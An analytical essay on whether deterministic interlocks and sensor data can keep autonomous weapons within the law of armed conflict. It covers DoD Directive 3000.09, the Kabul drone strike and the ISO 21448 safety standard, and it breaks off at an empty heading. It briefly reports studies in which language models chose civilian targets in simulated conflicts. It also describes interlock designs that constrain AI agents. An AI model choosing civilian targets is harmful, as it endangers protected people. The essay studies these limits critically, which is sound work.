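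A timer that disables a weapon after two hours is a deterministic interlock. It does not sense its surroundings, but it helps a commander meet a legal duty.

Other governments also place responsibility on people. In 2019 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Blycha and colleagues note that Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI. Even the ICRC, which wants to ban many autonomous weapons, agrees that commanders and combatants must make the legal determination. The disagreement is over whether a commander can make that determination before launch, for targets he has not seen.

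### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon last reissued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike, so a commander can exercise the required judgment when deciding to launch.

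After launch, the weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The duty to follow the law of war falls on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

Three senior officials must check the design of most new autonomous weapons for these features before formal development, and senior officials review the weapons again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

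Limits on time and place can sometimes make up for poor recognition. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A missile that finds its target after launch may be unable to tell one tank from another. Some of these missiles still qualify as semi-autonomous because their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on.

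The directive also defines mistakes by human intent. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. Designers must reduce the risk of such engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive expressly rejects eliminating the risk by never engaging, which is what an interlock that always inhibits would do.

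An interlock can only compare the weapon's situation with written limits, so it cannot measure intent. If the weapon attacked a school bus inside the permitted area and period, it would have kept to both limits, but the attack would still be an unintended engagement under the directive.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of whether the department had issued it, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version.

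The memorandum fits the view that people carry the legal burden. As Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Congress has considered putting the human-judgement standard into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like. An interlock could check that an officer had approved a mission, but not whether he had thought about it enough.

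### What a nuclear strong link leaves to people

The best argument for this view comes from nuclear surety, where engineers never tried to encode lawfulness. A strong link checks that the engineered signal has arrived. It opens in the same way whether the target is a missile silo or a city, and whether or not the order is lawful.

The lawfulness of using nuclear weapons is unsettled. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that their use would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Engineers could build strong links without the court's answer because officers and lawyers consider legality before anyone sends the signal. In 2017 General John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal.

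On this reading, critics ask more of a conventional weapon's interlock than anyone asks of a nuclear one. The proper counterpart of a strong link would be an interlock on authorisation:

permit = (an authorised officer approved mission m) AND (the location is within m's area) AND (the time is within m's period)

Engineers can build this. The file that contains the mission orders can carry an authentication code, a string of bits calculated from the file's contents with a secret key. If anyone alters a coordinate, the code no longer matches. With a code 128 bits long, the chance that a stray string of bits matches is:

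2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

This probability is far smaller than the 6 × 10⁻⁸ for a sequence of 24 random events. It also holds however biased the source of the stray bits is, as long as that source has no access to the key or a stored copy of the code. As with the unique signal, the designers control both the sender and the receiver.

The comparison is weaker for the choice of target. People choose the target of a nuclear strike, and the weapon flies to the coordinates they set, so the strong link does not need to check what is there. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon approves only an area, a period and a kind of target. A learned component then selects the object to attack, so the officer has authorised a range of possible attacks without examining any of them.

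The two interlocks also apply to different periods. The nuclear safety property covers the time before authorisation, and a strong link no longer prevents anything once the right signal has arrived. The mistakes that worry critics of autonomous weapons happen after authorisation, during an approved mission. An interlock on authorisation could support a proof that the weapon never releases outside its mission, which would be valuable protection against accidents, theft and straying across a border.

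### The legal interlock

The "legal interlock" of Blycha and colleagues is the most explicit current proposal for enforcing limits this way. They designed it for AI agents in general, including ones that make payments between banks, and then adapted it to military missions.

The deterministic rules that a planner attaches to a mission order need not mean the same as the sentences they accompany. In one of the paper's examples, a contract tells a software agent to act "as a good agent". The paired rule requires the agent to call home five times every 24 hours for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. The rule enforces some conduct that the drafters have chosen, without defining a good agent. Blycha and colleagues accept that the alternative, restating the sentence in code, is difficult for open-textured standards such as reasonableness.

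Their design therefore avoids Hart's problem, and they do not claim to have solved it. A military order could keep the sentence "attack only military objectives" and add a rule that confines the weapon to a stretch of desert. The device would enforce that boundary, while people would remain responsible for applying the sentence.

Each time the system proposes a governed act, the interlock returns one of four verdicts. It can allow the act, deny it, or escalate it to a named person because the rules cannot settle it or require a human decision. It can also forward the question to a remote system, for example when a rule needs information that the device doesn't have. Denial and escalation have close counterparts in Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must break off the engagement or request its operator's input.

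A rule engine applies the deterministic clauses, so investigators can run a recorded decision again and check that the engine applied the clause correctly.

A separate "semantic evaluator", which can be a person, an AI model or a combination, assesses acts against the plain-language sentences. By default its assessment informs the verdict but has no authority to decide it. The drafters can also run it alongside a deterministic clause, so that an act that satisfies the clause but seems inconsistent with the sentence goes to a person.

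Blycha and colleagues restrict learned components more tightly. Such a component may deny an act, escalate it or demand another approval, but it can never turn a denial into permission. In simplified form:

allow = (the deterministic clauses permit the act) AND (no learned component objects)

If the learned component makes a mistake, it may fail to stop a harmful act, but it cannot permit one that the clauses forbid.

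For selected kinds of attack, the design adds a digital form of the two-person rule. A commander's interlock and a legal officer's interlock each hold a share of a credential, and the weapon can act only after both have contributed their shares, so one hacked device cannot release it. But both officers may make the same mistake if they rely on the same outdated map.

If radio contact is lost, an onboard chip can still deny an act, but escalations cannot reach anyone, so the weapon has to hold its fire or rely on the remaining rules. A recall order also has to wait until the link returns. Blycha and colleagues recognise that this matters legally, because an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful. They propose that the mission's authority lapse at preset limits. This restricts how long the weapon can operate unsupervised, although it may not end the attack as soon as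 the law would require.

There is little evidence yet on how well the design would work. Blycha and colleagues say their statements about preventing certain failures are design claims that still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible threats. They have begun simulations but have not reported quantitative results.

The closest evidence they cite comes from Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a deterministic layer around four advanced language models that answered questions for public agencies. The layer improved all four models across about 12,600 scored responses. Between 39 and 97 per cent of the effect came from checking that answers had citations and used authoritative sources. Such a layer can compare a source with an approved list, which is much easier than checking what a camera has seen. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limit their recommendations to single answers and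 exclude highly autonomous systems.

Blycha and colleagues defer lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They leave the judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and a semantic evaluator may inform these judgements but not make them. Despite its name, the legal interlock is therefore not meant to determine by itself whether an attack is lawful, and a new weapon would still need a legal review.

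### One clause taken apart

Suppose a planner writes the following clause for an armed drone:

*The drone may release a weapon only at an enemy armoured vehicle inside area K, between 14:00 and 16:00.*

A rule engine can process the whole clause, but it needs different kinds of input for each part:

| Part of the clause | Input | What the device can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Between 14:00 and 16:00 | A clock | The time, within a known error |
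| Inside area K | The drone's position, and the range and bearing to the object | The object's location, within a known error |
| An armoured vehicle | A label from a learned component | That the component produced this label |
| Enemy | Intelligence, or another label | That a file or a label describes the vehicle as enemy |

Engineers can deal with errors in the calculated position by adding a margin. If the drone is 2 kilometres from the object and its measured bearing to the object is wrong by half a degree, the calculated position shifts sideways by about 17 metres (2,000 × tan 0.5°). Suppose errors in the drone's own position and in the range add at most another 8 metres. The interlock can then require the calculated position to be at least 25 metres inside the boundary. As long as the errors stay within these bounds, the object is inside area K. An enemy may push the errors beyond these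 bounds by sending false satellite-navigation signals, so engineers would want a second way to check the drone's position. They would also need a margin for the weapon's miss distance and blast.

The label has no similar margin. The device checks whether the learned component has produced the words "armoured vehicle", so a school bus with that label satisfies the clause just as a tank does. Investigators who later reran the decision would get "allow" again, confirming that the rule engine had applied the clause correctly to a false input.

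Banning learned components from granting permission does not solve this problem, because the clause cannot permit an attack until a learned component supplies the label. To comply with the ban, the planner would have to write a clause that permits release based on time and place alone, and use the label only as a veto. The commander would then have to be willing for the weapon to strike anything in area K during those two hours. He might accept this for a patch of sea that contains only enemy warships, but he probably would not accept it for a road.

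The word "enemy" raises a similar difficulty. Blycha and colleagues propose that an interlock should refuse intelligence whose origin or digital fingerprint fails a check. This would expose a forged or altered file. But a genuine file could still be wrong, for instance if the enemy had abandoned the vehicle after an analyst wrote the report.

### Necessary conditions and the commander's judgement

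Even with perfect labels, an attack could satisfy this clause and still be unlawful. The tank might be parked beside a crowded clinic, or its crew might be climbing out to surrender. An authorised attack must meet the conditions on approval, area, period and target class, but meeting them all does not make it lawful.

A planner could add clauses about clinics and raised hands, but he would always miss some circumstance. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that anything the clauses omit remains unconstrained. They discuss a software agent that runs an online business, which could respect a spending ceiling and a list of approved trading partners and still mislead customers about prices.

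Defenders of authorisation interlocks reply that the commander's judgement supplies what the clauses leave out. Before launch, he considers what is in the area, how much military value the targets have and who could be hurt. He then sets limits such that, in his judgement, every attack within them would be lawful. The argument has two premises:

1. The weapon attacks only within the limits.
2. Every attack within the limits is lawful in the circumstances.

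If both premises are true, every attack is lawful. The interlock is meant to make the first one true, apart from any clause that depends on a label, and the commander is responsible for the second. The interlock also makes the commander's task easier. If he can trust it to keep the weapon inside a valley until four o'clock, he doesn't have to assess the next village or the evening traffic.

Blycha and colleagues compare such advance decisions to an investor's decision to set the prices at which shares are bought and sold. Each resulting trade is fairly attributed to him, although he made the decision earlier. The comparison supports holding the commander responsible, but it is less useful for judging whether his decision will turn out to be right. The investor's instruction depends on a price, which the exchange reports exactly, whereas the commander's limits are proxies for other facts,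 such as the absence of civilians.

The second premise therefore depends on how long those facts remain true. Suppose that a valley contains no civilian vehicles at launch, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of one every two hours. The chance that none arrives while the weapon is active is:

after 10 minutes: e^(−1/12) ≈ 0.92
after 2 hours: e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

A timer can stop the weapon while the commander's survey is still likely to be accurate, although it cannot detect a civilian vehicle. A ten-minute limit would suit an attack on a known column of tanks but would be of little use for a weapon meant to wait all day for a hidden missile launcher to appear.

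The 8 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle arrives within ten minutes does not necessarily make the launch unlawful, because the commander can weigh it against the military advantage like any other expected harm. If the weapon then hits a civilian vehicle, he may still have complied with the law.

This view therefore replaces the original safety property for targeting with a duty on the commander not to launch when the law forbids it, and a device that keeps the weapon within the limits the commander set. The device can be checked as well as a fuze can, as long as its conditions involve only authorisation, time and place, but the safety of the civilians in the valley still depends on the commander's forecast.

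In a crowded city, such a forecast may be impossible. Civilians are present throughout the day, and any limit on time or place strict enough to exclude them would make the weapon useless. A commander who uses the weapon there has to rely on it to distinguish its targets from everything else in the street.

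## Can sensor data settle whether a target is lawful?

Sharkey doubts that a weapon's sensor data can separate fighters from civilians, while Wood thinks the data can separate many military targets from their surroundings. A standard result in statistics lets us state this disagreement precisely.

### Two situations with one record

Let x be the record, meaning all the information the decision-maker has, such as images, radio signals, maps and intelligence reports. A rule takes x and returns "permit" or "inhibit". It makes an error if it permits an attack on a person or object that the law protects, or if it inhibits an attack on a lawful target.

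Suppose a soldier about to surrender and a soldier about to fire produce the same sensor data. A deterministic rule has to treat them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. Choosing at random would not help, because the rule would then have some chance of being wrong about each.

The same reasoning extends to all possible records. If the rule permits whenever it receives x, it is wrong with probability P(x, unlawful), the chance that this record and an unlawful target occur together. If it inhibits, it is wrong with probability P(x, lawful). The best it can do is to accept the smaller of the two, so over all records:

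P(error) ≥ Σₓ min[P(x, lawful), P(x, unlawful)]

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. A rule reaches it by going with the likelier status for every record.

Suppose that 1,000 encounters produce the same sensor record, and that the target is lawful in 900 of them and unlawful in 100. Permitting every attack results in 100 unlawful attacks, while inhibiting every attack forgoes 900 lawful ones. The lower bound is therefore 100 errors, or 10 per cent. Deciding by coin toss would produce about 500 errors, 50 of them unlawful attacks.

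The bound counts both kinds of error equally, but few people would. If one unlawful attack is as bad as w forgone lawful ones, permitting is as bad as forgoing 100w lawful attacks, while inhibiting forgoes 900, so inhibiting is better when w is above 9. A strict interlock in effect makes w infinite. It can always prevent unlawful attacks by inhibiting, but here it would also block all 900 lawful ones. A safe interlock is therefore still possible when lawful and unlawful targets produce identical records, but the weapon loses military use as more lawful targets share records with unlawful ones.

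"Unlawful" here describes what the target actually is, regardless of whether a court would blame the commander. The Rendulic rule judges a decision by the information reasonably available, so two commanders with identical information may both have acted lawfully even if one killed a fighter and the other a farmer. The bound still counts the farmer as an unlawful target.

### Adding a second sensor

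Now add a sensor that looks for some further signature, such as heat from a weapon that has just fired. Suppose it finds the signature in 95 per cent of the lawful cases and 10 per cent of the unlawful ones. The single record splits into two:

| Second sensor | Lawful | Unlawful | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature present | 855 | 10 | 10 |
| Signature absent | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 55 |

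The bound falls from 100 errors to 55. A rule that permits attacks only when the signature is present allows 10 unlawful attacks and blocks 45 lawful ones, far fewer errors than either earlier choice.

However, this sensor does not help a strict interlock. Unlawful targets occur with both records, so the interlock can exclude every unlawful attack only by inhibiting all 1,000. If the signature never occurred with an unlawful target, the interlock could permit 855 lawful attacks and no unlawful ones. For a guarantee, the 10 cases in the top row matter more than the overall accuracy.

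A weaker sensor may leave the bound unchanged. If it found the signature in 90 per cent of the lawful cases and 20 per cent of the unlawful ones, the smaller numbers would be the 20 unlawful cases with the signature and the 80 without it, which again add up to 100. A commander could still use the sensor to cut unlawful attacks from 100 to 20, but would also give up 90 lawful ones.

Extra information cannot raise the bound, because splitting a group cannot increase the sum of the smaller numbers. But only new information can lower it. If two cameras mounted side by side both show a man holding something long and dark, their agreement is poor evidence that the object is a rifle.

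### Classifiers and people

The derivation holds however the rule works, so it applies to a written condition, a neural network and an officer at a screen, as long as each has the same record. Determinism therefore does not cause the failure. Replacing a readable rule with a learned component does not remove the failure, because the component calculates its label from x and cannot add information about this particular target that is not in x.

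A learned component may still do much better than a rule that engineers write by hand, because training can find patterns that nobody knows how to describe. The error of any rule has two parts:

error = bound + avoidable error

Better software, or a better-trained soldier, reduces the avoidable part. Only a richer record reduces the bound.

An experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy shows how large the avoidable part can be for people. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The cadets watched staged clips of about 20 seconds and clicked to shoot or let the clip run. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. The researchers counted it correct to shoot a stranger with the rifle and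 to hold fire on one with the camera.

For a stranger in military clothing, the team's statistical model put the chance of a correct decision at 93.7 per cent with the rifle and 32.1 per cent with the camera, so about two cadets in three would have shot the person holding the camera. When the team darkened and blurred the clips for a second group, the figures fell to 87.3 and 19.6 per cent. The cadets did much better in another series with an ordinary phone, where the model gave 86.4 per cent for clear footage.

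The camera and the rifle did not look identical in the clear clips, so most of these mistakes were probably avoidable. Someone who knew that model of camera could have recognised it. Blurring, however, removes detail and can make two records the same. The cadets also stayed confident when they were wrong, which is a reason not to use an operator's confidence as a check.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also overlaid some clips with mock AI labels, which made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. This is weak evidence about real labels, because the mock labels were wrong as often as they were right, and many cadets stopped trusting them after the first mistake.

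### What people can add to the record

A sentry who is unsure about a man at a checkpoint can wait for him to finish his movement, call out to him, walk closer or ask a local resident who he is. The sentry may also know that a clinic up the road changes shifts at that hour. Each of these adds to x, so the bound now applies to a larger record.

Comparisons between soldiers and machines often fail to separate judgement from information. A soldier in the street may do better than a drone because he has better judgement or because he has more information. If he watches the drone's video on a screen instead, he loses only the information advantage.

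Machines can also add to the information available about a target. A drone can circle and look again, and software can check a map of aid offices if someone has compiled one. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes using object recognition to watch the area around a target and alert operators when more people appear. This use of AI gives operators information they would otherwise miss and leaves the decision to them.

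Waiting is risky, since the target may escape or attack first. Commanders may also allow no time to wait. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target generated with the help of AI. An officer with 20 seconds can add very little to what the software already shows on the screen, so his bound is close to the software's.

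### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. At a briefing less than three weeks later, General Kenneth McKenzie gave the military's account, which shows how hours of observation can fit two explanations (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

US forces were then evacuating people through Kabul's airport, where ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians on 26 August. In the 36 hours before the strike, US forces received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats. A recurring detail was that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. The Americans sent as many as six drones to watch a compound they believed ISIS-K planners were using.

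At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. Two men got out and received a bag from a third, and the strike team followed the car for the next eight hours. It picked up another man with a bag and stopped at a second compound, where the men later unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time a separate intelligence report indicated that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot with what the team took to be explosives. The passengers got out one by one. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit it.

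The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, which had an office in the second compound. According to Truthout, the supposed explosives were water containers.

Each observation fitted an attacker preparing a bomb, and each also fitted an aid worker on an ordinary day. An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other:

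odds after = odds before × P(observation | attacker) / P(observation | aid worker)

Aid workers often carry bags and make several stops, so for these observations the fraction is close to one, and collecting more of them barely changes the odds, however long the surveillance lasts. The make of car was also weak evidence. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) points out that the Corolla is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. McKenzie acknowledged that the intelligence was wrong about this car, so the report about supplies was not the independent confirmation it had seemed to be. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led a later investigation for the Air Force, said that US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been following.

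More information could have shown which explanation was correct. McKenzie said the belief in an imminent attack left no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a person's normal routine. The team could also have learned whose office the men were visiting.

The team could have avoided some of the failure even with the footage it had. A review found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard before the missile struck. Said's investigation found evidence of a child two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The official summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the failure to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one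 already believes, even when the evidence fits another explanation too.

The same summary found no violation of the law of war. Human Rights Watch (2021) disagreed, citing compelling evidence that the team had not taken all feasible steps before firing. Nobody disputes any longer that the people in the courtyard were civilians; the dispute is over what the team should have done with the time and information it had.

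In McKenzie's account, people made the assessment at every stage, so the case is not evidence that software would do worse. An interlock on time, place and approval would not have blocked the missile either, because the strike met the limits the officers had set.

### How much harm comes from misidentification

The best public figures come from US air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, an investigation for the New York Times, analysed 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Khan and her colleagues also visited the sites of many strikes and interviewed survivors. The two sources give different pictures:

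| Factor in the civilian harm | Pentagon records | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers took civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Attackers did not detect civilians | About 20% of cases | 37% of credible cases, nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |

The categories overlap, since one strike can involve both failures. The higher figures for misidentification are more believable, because a military that watches only from the air tends to record its mistakes as successes. When US forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, they reported killing 85 fighters. Their review later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers, and the survivors said there had been no fighters near the houses.

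These percentages don't give the chance that an identification is wrong. They describe strikes that harmed civilians, not all strikes, and the sites reporters could reach are not a random sample. They also combine avoidable mistakes with cases in which the record could not have settled the matter.

In November 2016 a US task force bombed what it believed was an explosives factory north of Raqqa. It had seen white bags, which it took for ammonium nitrate, in a walled compound, and trucks that stopped at Islamic State checkpoints. After the first strike it thought it saw secondary explosions, which seemed to confirm the theory. Reviewers later found that the flashes were reflections from a nearby building. The white bags fit either an explosives factory or a cotton gin, a plant that separates cotton fibre from seed, but images of activity at the compound over the previous six months showed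 that it was more likely to be a cotton gin. Those images were available to anyone who looked for them.

Before some strikes, analysts scanned the area for as little as 11 seconds and concluded that it held no civilians. Video from above also cannot show people inside a house or under a market awning. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. An image of the target at the moment of release could not have included them, although a wider view might have shown them approaching.

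### When the bound is zero, and how an enemy can raise it

The bound is zero when no sensor record that occurs with a lawful target also occurs with an unlawful one. This can happen because of physics, as with an incoming shell, or because only the enemy's air-defence radars use a particular waveform. Even then, the data settle only the target's identity, because no sensor measures whether the expected civilian harm would be "excessive".

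A commander can also lower the bound without improving the sensors, by limiting when and where an autonomous weapon is used, for example by sending it to an empty stretch of sea. The bound can never exceed the overall share of unlawful targets, because a rule that always permits an attack errs only on those targets. If the limits reduce protected lookalikes from 100 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 1,000, the bound falls to at most 0.1 per cent.

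An enemy can undo these gains. In the earlier example, the second sensor found a signature in 855 lawful cases and 10 unlawful ones. Suppose the fighters learn which signature attracts fire, and 400 of the 855 stop producing it. The signature is now present in 455 lawful and 10 unlawful cases, and absent in 445 lawful and 90 unlawful cases. The bound is 10 + 90 = 100, the same as without the second sensor. The sensor still meets its specification, and any test from before the change would still show a good result.

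Fighters did something like this in Iraq and Syria. A US military spokesman told Khan that the enemy lived among the local population, avoided large formations and used civilians as human shields. These tactics make fighters resemble civilians in every kind of record, including those that human analysts review.

The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian military trucks with zebra stripes, which may defeat recognition software because few such trucks appear in its training data. The stripes increase the avoidable error without making the trucks look civilian, and engineers can reduce that error again by adding striped trucks to the training set. A plain white van driven by soldiers is a more lasting problem because it looks like a civilian vehicle.

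### Recent tests of AI

Few published tests measure whether AI can tell lawful targets from protected ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on military images taken from the air and the ground, including images of small and partly hidden objects. To evaluate models trained on civilian data, the researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class, so a model that labelled both a bus and a tank "vehicle" would have been correct each time. A high score would therefore be evidence that a model can detect objects, which a weapon needs to do, but not that it can distinguish lawful targets from protected ones.

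*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) comes closer. It tested how well three small models that can interpret images directed defensive drones against approaching ones, some of which were civilian decoys. Every model confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one white quadcopter as civilian and proposed to capture it without destroying it, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the drone in the same picture as hostile. The difference therefore came from the models, which suggests that at least some of this error was avoidable. Larger and newer models may well avoid more of it.

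*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested decisions rather than perception by having three language models choose targets in simulated conflicts. All three selected some civilian targets, and they did so more often as the simulations went on. An accurate sensor would not fix this problem, because the fault is in how a model uses information about a target.

Shoker and Dorsey report that AI companies do not include international law or military decision support in the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell. They say the public evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties is poor and contested. They also argue that a test should cover the operators and the pace of work as well as the model, because a model that does well on a fixed set of images may perform differently when people have seconds to check thousands of its outputs.

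### What would settle the question for one class of target

For a particular class, such as army supply trucks in a given region, the two sides could largely settle their disagreement by experiment. Researchers would record encounters with the weapon's own sensors, at the ranges and in the weather where armed forces intend to use it. They would include realistic numbers of the civilian vehicles that most resemble the target. They would also need to establish each vehicle's status without relying on those sensors, for example by inspecting it or staging the scene. Strike reports would be unsafe as labels because a system trained on them would learn their errors, such as the false count of 85 fighters in the first report from Tokhar.

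The test data must also come from a separate collection. Thomas Pingel, who works on detecting landmines in aerial images, says that accuracies of 80 or 90 per cent are easy to reach without this precaution (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*). A separate team should then play the enemy and try to disguise its trucks as civilian ones.

A single pair of matching records with different legal status would refute the claim that the sensors fully separate the class. Showing that the bound is high is harder, because a classifier's errors may only mean that a better one is possible. The evidence would be strong if the best software and experienced analysts failed on the same pairs but succeeded once they were told one further fact, such as who had hired the truck. The missing information would then almost certainly lie outside the record.

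Trials cannot prove that the bound is zero, because even a long run without mistakes only limits how high the error rate can be in conditions like those of the test. To go further, engineers need a physical reason why nothing protected could produce the same sensor record as a lawful target. They have such a reason for incoming shells but not for trucks, because a requisitioned truck can look the same after the army has returned it to its owner.

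## Which hazards remain when nothing malfunctions

A weapon can destroy a requisitioned truck the day after the army returned it to its owner, even when the weapon's sensors, software and interlock all work as specified. Makers of automated cars face a similar problem when a car with no defect hits something it failed to recognise. They treat this separately from broken parts, under its own standard.

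### Two standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes both standards. The older one, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, in which a fault such as a failed chip or a programming error in a brake controller makes a system depart from its specified behaviour. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448 and usually known as SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without any such fault. It excludes hacking and deliberate abuse.

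ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. That is a fair assumption for an airbag, but a car that has to sense its surroundings can be dangerous while working as designed, because it may misperceive what is in front of it. ISO (2022) names machine learning as a particular concern. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms:

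- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. For example, a car may mishandle an uncommon road sign because nobody included that sign in the specification.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the short range of a sensor.

An insufficiency is harmless until something in the world, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes hard because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for another vehicle. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

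ISO concedes that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, since every copy of the car has them, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. Engineers can find faults by checking the product against its specification, but finding gaps in the specification requires comparing it with real-world conditions. Suchman drew on the same distinction when she argued that correct software may still be unreliable in use.

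The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Direct misuse can cause the dangerous behaviour itself, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Sending a weapon designed for the open sea into a harbour would also be direct misuse. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control, as when a driver who should be supervising the car falls asleep. An officer who approved a weapon's targets without looking at them would be misusing it in this way. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system.

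The standard's aim is the absence of "unreasonable risk", which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". This is much less exact than the nuclear criterion of four pounds of TNT. Manufacturers must therefore choose a measurable acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, which they can derive from traffic statistics.

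### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The same division works for a weapon that recognises tanks:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A tank alone in the desert, as in the trials | A bulldozer at long range, which the software took for a tank in the trials |
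| Unknown | A new type of harvester that the software would ignore | A new type of harvester that the software would take for a tank |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. If they know that the software confuses distant bulldozers with tanks, they can improve it or restrict its use. They look for unknown hazards with long trials, simulations and monitoring after the product enters service, and can treat any they find in the same way. Finally, they estimate the remaining risk.

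The designers of an interlock can explicitly exclude bulldozers as targets but overlook harvesters. The interlock would then prevent an attack on a harvester only if it happened to confine the weapon to an area without farms, such as an uncultivated desert.

### From sensor to release

The weapon considered here has a learned component that selects targets and an interlock that checks the commander's authorisation, the area, the period and the authentication code on the mission file, which covers the target profile and the intelligence behind it. For each step, the table lists one malfunction and one hazard that arises without a malfunction. Unless otherwise stated, the object is inside the permitted area and period.

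| Step | Malfunction | Does the interlock stop it? | Hazard without malfunction | Does the interlock stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A transmission error alters a record | Yes, because the code no longer matches | A genuine record is years out of date | No |
| Sensor | The camera sends a frozen image | No, unless it also checks for fresh images | Fog hides the markings on an ambulance | No |
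| Learned component | A memory fault changes "bus" to "tank" | No | The software labels a bulldozer "tank" | No |
| Target profile | A technician loads an unapproved profile | Yes, because the code does not match | The approved profile also fits civilian vehicles | No |
| Commander's limits | A navigation fault takes the weapon across the boundary | Yes, if the interlock has a second source of position | Civilians enter the area after approval | No, although a timer shortens the exposure |
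| Release | A short circuit sends a release signal before the permitted period | Yes, if it cannot bypass the interlock | The weapon releases correctly at a crew that has just surrendered | No |

The interlock stops four of the six malfunctions and none of the hazards without malfunction, but ISO's division between the two does not guarantee this result. An interlock responds only to whether its condition is true, whatever the cause. If a memory fault mislabels an object inside the area, the weapon can still fire because the condition is true. The interlock also blocks an attack on a bulldozer outside the area when the software mistakes it for a tank without any malfunction, because the condition is false.

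ISO's division is still a good guide, because engineers can usually describe a malfunction as a departure from something they specified. A device can compare a code, a position or a clock reading with its specified value. A bulldozer that looks like a tank doesn't depart from the specification, so a device has no value to compare it with.

### Ten thousand engagements

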